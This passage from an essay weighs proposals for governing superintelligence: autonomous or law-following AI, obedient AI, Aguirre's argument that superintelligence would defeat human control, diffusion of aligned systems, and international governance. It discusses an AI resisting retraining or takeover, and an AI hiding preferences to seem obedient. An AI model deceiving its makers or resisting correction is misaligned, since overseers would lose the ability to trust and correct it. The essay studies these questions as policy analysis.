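Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that their conclusion is speculative and that they looked at only a few techniques. They leave open whether current training produces static or dynamic alignment, although much depends on the answer. Slowing the race between developers, requiring independent risk assessments and making companies liable for harm, all of which they favour, would plausibly reduce both risks. They make a good case that aligned AGI would be dangerous under present conditions, but they don't show that it would be dangerous under all conditions, so their paper supports premise 5 only in part.

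### An AI that belongs to nobody

To resolve the dilemma, Friederich proposes an AGI that serves society across generations and obeys no individual. He compares it to academia, whose norms of scepticism and disinterestedness help it withstand powerful people who want research to suit them. He also compares it to an energy system, which can supply everybody whether the state or private companies own it. The AGI would resist anyone who tried to take it over, and would make sure newer systems did the same.

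To do this, it would need goals of its own, and some might be surprising. Friederich mentions a preference for people not to cluster in big cities, or for certain kinds of art. He calls the arrangement a symbiosis because humans would go along with such preferences in return for the AGI's help.

He sees reasons not to build an obedient AGI first and make it autonomous later. Copies of the obedient version might have spread by then. He also suggests that aiming for obedience could encourage deception. If a system expects its makers to deploy it only when it seems perfectly obedient, it has a reason to hide any other preferences. He notes that children who grow up with harsh punishment lie more, perhaps for a similar reason.

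The proposal leaves out how anyone would change the AGI's rules. Citizens of liberal democracies would presumably choose the first version. If a parliament could then retrain the AGI, the parliamentary majority would control it and could one day order it to keep them in office. If nobody could retrain it, the first generation would bind every later one to its mistakes. Later generations can overthrow an ordinary constitution, but they probably couldn't overthrow a superintelligence that was defending itself.

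Friederich sees a similar problem abroad. If the AGI insisted on human rights and democracy, autocracies would build their own. If it were flexible enough for autocracies to accept, it would protect rights less well at home. He hopes AGI would make democracies so rich that other countries would agree to become more democratic to share the wealth. This would work best if democracies built AGI first, but he also thinks racing to build it is one of the main causes of misalignment.

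### Machines that follow the law

A more modest idea is an AI that obeys its operators only within the law. *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, an essay that mostly defends obedient AI, suggests that governments should use only systems that put the constitution and other laws first. If the constitution fixed the date of an election, a president's AI would refuse to help her postpone it. Citizens could also use freedom-of-information requests to see what she had asked it to do.

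The people who make and interpret the law would ultimately decide what a law-abiding AI could do. Where the constitution gives all power to one party, the AI would serve that party. In a democracy, the president could try to change the law or appoint friendlier judges, but that is slower and more public than giving an order to an AI that obeys her, so her opponents would at least have some warning.

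The law can also be unclear when it matters most. When Yoon declared martial law, his soldiers had a few hours to decide whether to obey. South Korea's Constitutional Court did not rule against him until the following April. An army of law-following machines could judge such a declaration for themselves, refuse to move until a court had ruled, or obey the president until a court stopped them. Their designers would have to choose one of these rules beforehand, and that choice might matter more than anything in the constitution.

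### Machines that refuse to help with a coup

Anthropic's rule that Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even Anthropic, could cover some cases that the law would miss. But Anthropic also sets the rule. It calls Claude's constitution "the final authority on our vision for Claude", but the document doesn't specify who is in charge of changing it or who has to approve the changes, according to thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. He also thinks it is far too early to make the constitution hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft about some of the hardest questions people have ever faced.

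An article on the legal website Lawfare asks where Anthropic gets the power to give Claude's constitution the authority of a constitution. The law professor Yuval Shany credits Anthropic with unusual openness but observes that the document generally puts the company's interests ahead of those of users and operators, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

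Suppose Anthropic's leaders wanted help with a coup. If its training had worked, Claude would refuse. The leaders could then rewrite the part of the constitution that tells Claude to refuse, and train a new model. Claude is not supposed to stop them, because Anthropic also trains it not to undermine human oversight. Anthropic has good reason to do this, since training often goes wrong and a model that resisted correction might be defending bad values. But it means that Anthropic would control any superintelligence it built this way, whatever the constitution told the system to refuse.

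The refusal could still be useful, because retraining the model takes time, computing power, and employees who might tell someone. In the earlier example, a president who needed ten offices to cooperate had about an 11% chance of postponing the election if people ran all ten, and 51% if obedient AI ran seven. If those seven offices instead use a model that can refuse, and she has an 80% chance of getting it to comply, perhaps by having it retrained, her chance of success is 0.8³ × 0.8, or about 41%. The AI is only a small obstacle because all seven offices use the same model, so she has to get it to comply only once. The model would have to comply no more than about 21% of the time to protect the election as well as the human officials did.

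A company could make its rules harder to change by requiring several people to approve any retraining, or by announcing changes in advance. This would help against a lone plotter, but the people who had to approve changes would then hold the power jointly. If the company made the rules impossible to change, the AI would hold the power.

The people who formally approve the rules might not decide what the next system does. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), and this speeds up development of the next model. If AI systems one day did all the work of training their successors, human overseers might approve changes they didn't understand.

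### The case for full obedience

Despite its suggestion about governments and the law, *Machines of Faithful Obedience* would leave most moral judgement to people. It calls for AI systems that obey their instructions and report honestly on what they do, but they wouldn't need to love humanity or be incapable of harm. The essay treats intelligence and obedience as independent qualities, so a system could find a cure for cancer without having views about how people should live. This approach is attractive because humans could correct their mistakes, whereas an autonomous system with slightly wrong values might not let them.

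The essay compares alignment to cryptography, where a long enough key can make a successful attack as unlikely as anyone wants, although the surrounding software can still have bugs. It expresses hope that developers can also keep making AI more obedient, but acknowledges that nobody knows how many resources each improvement will require.

The essay also gives a very good argument against its own position. It considers disobedience like that of Edward Snowden, Mark Felt and Stanislav Petrov essential to protecting humanity, but doubts that governments would willingly deploy AI that behaved this way. Snowden revealed secret American surveillance programmes. Felt, the source known as "Deep Throat", leaked information about Watergate to reporters. Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided in 1983 that a warning of an American missile attack was a false alarm.

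To make up for the loss, the essay recommends keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions, making sure they don't just approve whatever the AI suggests, and letting AI mature in business before governments rely on it. These precautions are sensible, but a leader with an obedient AI could stop consulting the people involved. A rule that the AI must put the law first would be harder for her to evade, but the AI would then no longer be fully obedient to her. Somebody else would have to write the rule and prevent her from changing it.

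The essay argues that the world could cope with some badly behaved AI as long as most computing power ran systems that obeyed "responsible actors" and people worked on their defences. This may be true, but the power argument concerns the case where the person with most of the computing power is not responsible.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI to remain under direct human control, with duties like those of a professional adviser. It would be loyal to human interests, explain what it was doing, and get informed consent for important decisions. It could also forecast a decision's consequences so that people would know what they were agreeing to. This would help the president understand what postponing the election would lead to, but it wouldn't necessarily help the voters, because an adviser is normally loyal to a client. If the president is the client, the AI can serve her very well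 while harming the voters. If the public is the client, somebody has to decide what the public wants, and that person could become the holder.

### If nobody could be the holder

All these proposals assume that people could decide whom a superintelligence obeys, or at least what it refuses to do. Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) argues that on the current path they could not. It counts a system as under meaningful human control only if people can understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre argues that a superintelligence would defeat such control because it would be faster, more strategic and more capable than the people trying to restrain it. The paper also argues that the gap in speed and depth of thought would make control impossible or meaningless even if the system were perfectly aligned, and that competition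 would push companies to delegate more to it.

He illustrates the problem with a chief executive who lives at a fiftieth of her company's speed. While she sleeps for eight hours, her staff live through 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. As Jack Clark of Anthropic retells it in *Import AI 435* (2025), the staff mean well but can't wait for her, so they work around her until the company is running itself. Clark finds the analogy "quite persuasive".

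When Aguirre says that superintelligence would absorb power, he means that the first country or company to build one would not control it for long, if at all. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI newsletter November 2025* (2025) presents this as a correction to the "dangerous assumption" that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain unprecedented wealth and power.

If Aguirre is right in the strongest sense, premise 1 is false, because no superintelligence would reliably try to do what its holder wanted. In the formula, p would be close to zero and m would hardly matter. The power argument would then fail, although t, the risk of a takeover, might still justify a ban. When people oppose superintelligence for both reasons, the more certain they are that nobody could control one, the weaker their argument that someone would use it to become a tyrant.

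However, the analogy of the slow executive has the same limit as Aguirre's point about speed, because an AI that its holder can't supervise may still be trying to do what she wants. The executive's staff may still be trying to make her rich and put her competitors out of business, even though they have stopped asking for her approval. To refute premise 1, Aguirre would have to show that the AI's efforts would not serve its holder, either because nobody could align it or because it would drift from her wishes while she was too slow to notice.

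Even temporary control could be enough for a coup. A president who kept control for six months might use that time to replace her army and abolish her courts, and it would do little for her victims if the AI later replaced her too. Aguirre also allows that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory, if developers expanded its abilities gradually and proved mathematically that it would behave as intended. They would have to change nearly everything about how they work now, so his argument is mainly about the current path, whereas the power argument for a permanent ban has to cover every path.

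### The dispute of November 2026

By autumn 2026, AI companies were arguing about the dilemma in public. In September, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, Microsoft's models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft to train any models.

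In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The Straits Times reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, warned against a "handover" of society, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned against losing "agency and control".

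Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, which should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) describes him as separating the question of whether machines should govern people, which he opposes, from whether they should do more of people's work by themselves. But he thinks it is often desirable to let AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish, according to *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (Ya Libnan, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also accused rival chief executives of relying on slogans, and that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman,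 agreed with him.

Amodei's distinction is clear enough for cars and cancer drugs, but less clear for a tax office that lets an AI decide whom to audit or a legislature that lets one draft its bills. The passage Joy quoted describes people who come to be governed by machines without ever voting for it, because they have delegated one sensible task after another. Amodei may have had something similar in mind when he said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, and to limit how far AI can develop more powerful systems on its own.

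His answer is also more specific than the demand to keep humans in charge, because it requires democratic control. The general demand would allow a dictator to control an obedient superintelligence.

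## Giving many people their own aligned superintelligence

A dictator with an obedient superintelligence would be less dangerous if everyone else had one too. His subjects could use theirs to expose his plans, and other countries could use theirs to build defences against him. Some people therefore want to spread aligned superintelligence widely instead of banning it, an approach called diffusion. If diffusion worked, premise 5 would be false and the power argument would give no reason for a permanent ban.

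### Owning a copy and renting one

A developer can publish a model's weights so that anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards. The developer can't take the weights back. If the model were an obedient superintelligence, everyone who ran it would have their own.

Most people today use the strongest AI through a company that keeps the weights on its own computers and offers access, free or paid, under its own rules. A billion people might use a superintelligence this way, but the company could refuse their requests, change how the system answered, or cut them off. Since its commands would override theirs, the company would be the only holder. It could therefore keep a promise to give everyone superintelligence and still have all the unchecked power.

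Central control has the big advantage that it could give people many of the benefits of superintelligence without giving them weapons. The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* suggests that ordinary people could use superhuman medical researchers to create drugs, while whoever ran the system made sure it would not help with bioweapons. Power would still be concentrated in the hands of those running the system.

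A few states or firms might instead each have a superintelligence and keep one another in check. Everyone else would have to hope that this rivalry protected them.

### What the companies promise

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues in the company's *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026) for giving everyone a personal superintelligence that shares its user's goals. People want incompatible things, he writes, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to all of them. He would let people check each other instead, as they do in markets and democracies. He argues that someone with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He expects wide access to improve computer security too, because people with superhuman security skills would repair their own systems.

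Two equally skilled lawyers balance each other because a judge hears both sides before anything happens, but nobody reviews a virus before an attacker releases it. The attacker has to release it only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people, so an equally clever biologist working on defense doesn't offset the attacker.

Zuckerberg would deal with biological weapons mainly by controlling dangerous materials and approving new treatments faster. He points out that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble, and he would change the strategy if harmful examples began to appear. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* objects that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle irreversible harm. The column's writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of Meta, but the objection is strong regardless,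 because the first harmful example might be a pandemic.

Sam Altman has made similar promises for OpenAI. In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that either a handful of companies would control superintelligence or people would hold power in a decentralised way, which he thought much better. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set the goal of giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI" in *Built for broad benefit*. But The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* notes that the April principles are about user access and don't offer competing providers as an alternative. Under those principles, OpenAI might be the only holder of superintelligence.

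Publishing the weights would go further, but it might not end a company's influence. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, but thinks only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta-designed systems (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

In OpenAI's latest statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say they want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want AI companies to agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). A limit would make it less dangerous to give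 many people their own superintelligence, since a weaker system is less likely to invent a weapon that nobody can stop. However, anyone who secretly exceeded the limit would have an advantage over everyone who kept to it.

### Making defence easier

Whether diffusion is safe depends largely on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with defending. Thick castle walls favoured defenders until attackers had cannon that could break through the walls. If superintelligence made defence easier, people could have powerful systems without trusting each other much. If it made attack easier, one hostile person might be able to do serious harm to everyone else.

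Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks political freedom depends on this balance too. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that decentralised and democratic societies thrive when defence is easy, and he expects people to fight until the strongest rules when it is hard. He therefore wants inventors to concentrate on technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without handing more power to central authorities. He calls this "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", or d/acc.

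He illustrates it with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Cheap air testers can detect the new virus within a day of its identification, and any modern medical facility can make the vaccine from published instructions. Filters already clean the air in most buildings. About 60% of people wear masks when their testers beep and stay home when they are infected, which is enough to stop the virus spreading. These measures protect people without a superintelligent ruler, and without anyone having to make sure that every biologist is a good person.

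Buterin does not think spreading AI is enough. If attacks remained easy, he says, there would be a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking charge as everyone's protector and never giving up power. He would begin with AI tools instead of highly autonomous agents, and eventually connect human minds and machines so closely that the superintelligence was partly human.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that there may not be time to build defenses. Air filters and secure computers take years to install, and some people in AI safety expected superintelligence within about six years. His first answer is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, to give them a reason to secure it. If liability weren't enough, he would want a way to cut available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

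One way to do this would be to build industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies all sign an approval every week. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could switch off their rivals' machines while keeping their own running. However, any one of the three bodies could still shut down all the chips by refusing to sign.

### A million holders

Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been good or mixed, but the urn might contain a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing crimes and at acting together. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", something cheap and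 easy to make that could kill everyone or nearly everyone.

If there is one, the number of holders matters a great deal. Suppose that n people have a superintelligence and that each has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million, the results are:

| Holders | Chance of a catastrophe within a year | Within ten years |
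|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 million | 63% | 99.995% |

Considering moral diversity alone, Forethought recommends a range for the number of powerholders that goes up to a million. A million people can safely share a vote, but it may not be safe for all of them to know how to cause a catastrophe.

Good defences would change the result. If each holder has a one-in-a-million chance per year of *trying* to cause a catastrophe, and defenders stop 99% of attempts, a million holders create a risk of only about 1% a year. But if all eight billion people had a superintelligence, there would be about 8,000 attempts a year, and defenders would have to stop all but one in 800,000 to keep the risk that low.

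Nobody knows the real value of p, but it isn't zero. Nielsen discusses Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, including trained scientists. Its leaders decided to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. Their attacks killed dozens of people, but according to the historian Charles Townshend, police found enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill over four million. Most groups like this have been less competent, but a superintelligence could make up for that.

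Alignment would not solve this problem, because an obedient superintelligence would help a cult leader who had one. Developers could build it to refuse to help, but Nielsen expects militaries, open-source groups and people who love knowledge for its own sake to want versions with fewer limits. He also cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful for creating pandemic agents.

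Nielsen thinks it would be hard to withhold only the dangerous knowledge, because any deep understanding of the world is "dual use". Quantum mechanics helped lead to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons, and he argues that people could not have had the benefits without the weapons. He concludes that the issue is how much destructive power a superintelligence confers, whether a human or the machine itself uses it.

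But one of his examples partly supports Zuckerberg. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed there was a very simple way to make a bomb. After he said so, at least two people came up with plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is hard to get. Controlling materials can therefore work even when the knowledge has spread, but it would be much less effective against a virus that someone could make with ordinary laboratory supplies.

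Nielsen doesn't want a single holder of superintelligence either. He favours work that strengthens defence and governance outside the AI companies, but admits he can't see a complete path to success.

### Whoever attacks first

Seth Herd, who thinks a secure ruler would probably be kind, came to that position partly because he feared what many AGI holders would do to each other. In his 2024 forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he predicts that the first AGIs will follow human orders. Their holders could try to stop anyone else from building one, but might decide against it because it could be bloody or start a nuclear war. More and more people would then have AGIs capable of improving themselves.

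Eventually, someone might tell their AGI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, perhaps underground or far from Earth, and keep getting smarter until it had a weapon that would beat everyone else. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, though all would be better off if nobody did. The players get only one turn, so they can't punish a traitor later. He expects the most vicious AGI holders to move first, because decent people would hesitate to risk mass destruction.

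A commenter saw a contradiction. If the first attack would win, an early holder could also prevent all further AGIs, and if prevention was too difficult, an attack would fail too. Herd replied that the abilities would be the same but the wrong person might use them. A well-meaning holder might wait, which would give a worse one time to catch up.

### The debate between Herd and cousin_it

In 2026, Herd debated the question with another forum writer, cousin_it. They exchanged private drafts for about a month, revising their statements roughly ten times to answer each other, and ended still disagreeing. Herd argued that a single holder would be less risky than giving everybody an AI capable of taking over the world, while cousin_it argued that rule by an elite was the more certain danger.

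cousin_it thinks people have usually been worse off when their rulers were less accountable, even if the rulers didn't need their labour. The early United States didn't need the labour of Native Americans, and it treated them terribly, though Herd blames that on the desire for land. cousin_it also doubts that the ruler would keep an honest AI adviser, since rulers have always liked people who agree with them.

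According to cousin_it, spreading power has usually helped the people who received it. He says the regular famines that killed many millions of people in India under British rule stopped at independence. This is a good argument for spreading political power, such as the votes Indians gained. It offers little support for giving everyone a superintelligence, which someone could use to make a virus.

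cousin_it's answer is that the world's defences would improve along with its weapons. Somebody else's AI could cure a virus from a basement laboratory, police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone, and a government's AI could stop a cyberattack. Larger weapons would be easier to detect. People with small AIs could then resist the powerful and look after themselves, but could not destroy the world.

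Herd thinks this would require defence to win against every kind of weapon, including kinds nobody has thought of yet. If there were ten kinds, and defenders had an independent 90% chance of coping with each, they would have about a 35% chance of coping with all ten. Herd compares a widely available AGI to a gun that could turn into a nuclear weapon, unlike ordinary guns, whose power is roughly fixed.

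In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, the longer version of his case, Herd argues that preventing such weapons would take constant surveillance of factories and computers as they became smaller and more scattered. Bostrom imagined an extreme version, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. Whoever ran such a system would have the concentrated power that diffusion is meant to prevent. Herd concedes that encryption might let many parties share the surveillance and keep most information private.

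When a commenter said that weapons of mass destruction were getting easier to build, cousin_it denied this trend. He said that only powerful countries can make nuclear weapons, and that powerful countries have always been able to kill huge numbers of people, as the Mongols did. He conceded that someone might one day build a machine in a basement that could threaten the world, but he was much more certain that overlords would be dangerous.

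Herd has the better argument about defence, because a single failure could be enough to cause disaster. His case for one ruler is weaker, since it also requires that ruler to turn out well. He says he would be undecided between the two dangers if he weren't worried about misalignment, which becomes more likely when many people race to build stronger systems. The power argument assumes that alignment has been solved, and in that case he might no longer favour a single ruler.

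Herd says he and cousin_it agree that it would be better not to build superintelligence, or else to build a value-aligned one, and cousin_it says much the same. They disagree about which outcome would be worse if people built obedient superintelligence anyway.

### The same model on a bigger computer

Even if everyone had the same superintelligence, they would not have the same power. Someone with a laptop might run one copy slowly, while a company with several data centres might run a million copies quickly. The company could have its copies work on a million different problems, or make a million attempts at the same one.

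Meta's releases in August show a smaller version of this difference. The company published the weights of Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer, and promised to do the same for a version of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) called them the largest American open-source models. Anyone may download such models, but bigger ones need more expensive hardware, and people who can afford it can also run more copies.

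Zuckerberg counts on this inequality for safety. He expects the police and the army to use the same models as criminals but with far more computing power, and sometimes to have better models. He also wants AI companies to give the American government unfinished versions of new models, so that it can fix weaknesses before the public gains access. These are reasonable ways to stop criminals, but they would also give a head of government who wanted to escape her country's courts better AI than the people trying to stop her.

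Herd also argues that a state strong enough to stop every private superweapon could probably crush any private resistance. He considers whether small AIs might at least make oppression harder, as some people say private guns do. He doubts it, because a ruler whose power came from AI would not depend on people's loyalty and could control much of what they heard about the resistance.

Meta plans to offer everyone a free version of its AI and to auction extra computing power. An auction favours people with money, so a billionaire could outbid a village for the computing power the village needed to defend itself against him.

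Self-improving AI could make the inequality much worse. Zuckerberg acknowledges that such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else combined. At that efficiency, it would need only about 1% of the world's computing power to do so. With 5%, it would have about 84% of the world's effective computing power.

His solution is for AI companies to build enough data centres to keep their self-improving systems competitive while leaving "the significant majority" of computing power to people's own goals. But in this example people have 95% of the computing power and still lose. They would also need the improvements, so a company would have to give away its greatest advantage immediately after discovering it.

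### A balance among a few

Spreading superintelligence among a few governments would avoid the problem of a million potential terrorists. After discussing his 2024 post with readers, Herd concluded that the world might survive if a handful of governments each controlled a superintelligence, "but not indefinitely". He notes that nuclear deterrence has worked so far, with only nine participants. He thinks the most plausible balance is between the United States and China, with nuclear weapons discouraging each from sabotaging the other's AI.

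Deterrence works by making a failed attack much worse for the attacker than peace. Suppose a cautious holder of a superintelligence values victory at 100, continued peace at 50 and a failed attack at −1,000. She should attack only if she is more than about 95% sure of winning. A reckless holder who also values victory at 100, but peace at 10 and failure at −50, should attack if he thinks his chance is better than 40%. Peace depends on the most reckless holder, and adding holders makes it more likely that one is reckless.

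These calculations also show that Herd's prisoner's dilemma is not inevitable, because attacking would be a bad choice for almost everyone if the victims could always retaliate. But the chance of winning would change whenever an AI invented a new weapon or a better defence, and Herd doubts that any balance could stay stable through such changes. Even the cautious ruler might eventually believe that her chance had reached 96%, or fear that her rival's had.

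Peaceful competition could be bad for ordinary people too. cousin_it argues that a ruler who spends resources on his people has less to spend on competing, so the rulers who care least about their people will tend to win. Herd expects superintelligence to make the world so rich that even 1% of its output would give people more than they have ever had. cousin_it replies that competitors can use up any amount of wealth. A ruler who feared losing everything might well think 1% was too much to give up.

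A balance between countries would contradict premise 2, since no holder could overpower all the others, though it would do little about premise 3. An American superintelligence might stop China's leader from conquering the world, but it wouldn't protect a Chinese dissident from an automated police force, and a Chinese one wouldn't make an American president obey the courts.

The holders might also cooperate. Herd hopes that the first few would agree to a worldwide moratorium on further AGI, enforce it with their own systems and share the benefits. They would then work on a value-aligned superintelligence and launch it before a sociopath gained control of one of their existing systems. This could prevent a war, but a few rulers would have agreed to keep superintelligence from everyone else, and whether the public could trust them would depend on who could hold them to the agreement.

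## Accepting superintelligence under legitimate shared governance

A few rulers who agreed among themselves to keep superintelligence from everyone else would be hard to trust, but a body that had to answer to the public might be easier. Many people who want to stop superintelligence today would let such a body build one eventually. They object to a superintelligence that is unsafe or whose owner nobody could hold to account, and they think both problems might be fixable. If they are right about accountability, premise 5 is false and a ban could end.

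### "For as long as necessary"

MIRI wants a moratorium that would last "for as long as necessary". In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that the wait is for people to be able to build a superintelligence and steer it well, which he said would be "the single greatest thing that humanity could do for our future flourishing".

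The host, Spencer Greenberg, replied that even a controllable system would worry him, because of the power it would give whoever controlled it. Bourgon agreed that this problem would remain after the safety problems were solved. He asked whether anyone should trust companies, governments or individuals with that much power, and whether people even know how to govern such a technology democratically. But he listed these as questions to answer before building a superintelligence, and didn't suggest that they might be unanswerable.

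It is less clear whether Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, opposes superintelligence permanently. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) calls for an international prohibition and names no conditions for lifting it. Miotti's main reason is that there is "no technical solution in sight" that would keep humans in control, which leaves open the possibility that one will be found later. But he also writes that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, developing a technology that could overpower any government's security forces. An obedient superintelligence could do that too, so this second reason would still apply if alignment were solved.

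The most complete "not yet" plan is the July 2026 proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four colleagues to delay superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls it the "least bad plan we currently know of". The United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios), with several companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely towards superintelligence".

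Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan, summarizes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would jointly control the supply of AI chips, inspect each other's data centres, and raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as good as the best human geniuses and use them to work on alignment. In the scenario, superintelligence follows in 2040, but Alexander thinks people should wait until 2100 if the AIs say they need that long to be sure.

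He argues against waiting forever, in part because arms control treaties tend to collapse within a few decades. The plan also estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using those chips could become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade. The slowdown is therefore meant to provide more time, and the plan aims to produce results before that time runs out.

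### Who gets a say

The philosopher John Rawls thought political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. A superintelligence would affect everyone, so by this standard a very large number of people would have to find its rules acceptable.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that the choice of rules matters because, when an AI system stops people from doing what they want, the people who decided on its goals are coercing them. An official who writes the rules for an automated police force coerces the people it arrests, even if they never meet. The degree of coercion depends partly on whether people can switch to another system. Someone who dislikes one chatbot usually can, but nobody could if there were only one superintelligence.

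Plan A does badly on representation. Alexander describes countries other than the United States and China as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" that would get access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. He considers even this a nice gesture, since no other country could do much with AI by itself. He may be right about that, and it would let the two governments ignore India, but Indians have no reason to accept it as a justification.

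Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, explains in much more detail who would decide what. He models the project on Intelsat, which several countries set up in 1964 to own the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project because people will probably use AGI mostly for commerce.

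The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus some countries essential for making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop all frontier AI training outside the project, and the project would eventually build superintelligence. The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other founders 15% between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

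With these nine founders, the United States could block any major decision, but it would need five of the other eight to pass one. Together the founders have 67% of the votes, just over two-thirds, so they would never need anyone else's, though they contain less than a tenth of the world's people. MacAskill admits that this is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything.

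Even that defence depends on the wording. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but omits the requirement that the founders separately agree. Companies may buy non-voting shares in the project. If they bought the whole 23% for sale, and the total excluded those shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to make every major decision by itself. The omission is probably a slip in what MacAskill calls work in progress, but it shows how easily one missing clause could give a single country control of a shared project.

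Bostrom has suggested a different arrangement, in which one or more companies develop AGI under government rules and sell shares to investors worldwide. He thinks this would be very imperfect but practical, especially if AGI arrives soon. It would give a say to people in countries that MacAskill's founders leave out, provided that they or their governments could afford shares.

### Taking power back

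A legitimate body also needs a way to lose its power. MacAskill's treaty would be temporary, with new arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat is a somewhat encouraging precedent. The United States began with about 61% of it under interim agreements and gave up its majority when permanent agreements took effect in 1973. But a country that had run a superintelligence for five years might have much less reason to compromise, because a superintelligence could help it refuse to renegotiate in a way that communications satellites could not.

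MacAskill therefore wants physical safeguards as well. Half the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. He suspects that the United States would not accept this. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. A country could then withdraw its contribution, but if it owned 2% of the chips, the loss would barely affect the others.

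### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Governments might accept more equal terms if they negotiated before knowing who will build superintelligence first, because the winner would have nothing to gain from sharing. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that rivals such as the United States and China should agree in advance to share power and resources. Most people would prefer a guaranteed 20% share to a 20% chance of everything.

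The argument assumes that each extra slice of the world is worth less than the one before. Suppose, for example, that the value of a share s to a government is √s, with the whole world worth 1. A sure 20% is then worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.2. In general, a government that thinks it has a chance p of winning everything should accept any guaranteed share larger than

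p²

If the United States thinks its chance of winning is 80% and China thinks its own is 20%, they will accept as little as 64% and 4% of the world, respectively. That leaves about a third to bargain over. If each thinks its own chance is 80%, they will demand a total of 128%, and no deal is possible. A government that is 99% sure of winning will demand 98%. A deal therefore gets harder to reach as the likely winner becomes clearer, or when both sides are overconfident.

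Some leaders would not fit this formula. One who wanted the whole world to follow his religion might think 20% of the world was worth at most a fifth as much as all of it, and he would then have no reason to prefer the guarantee.

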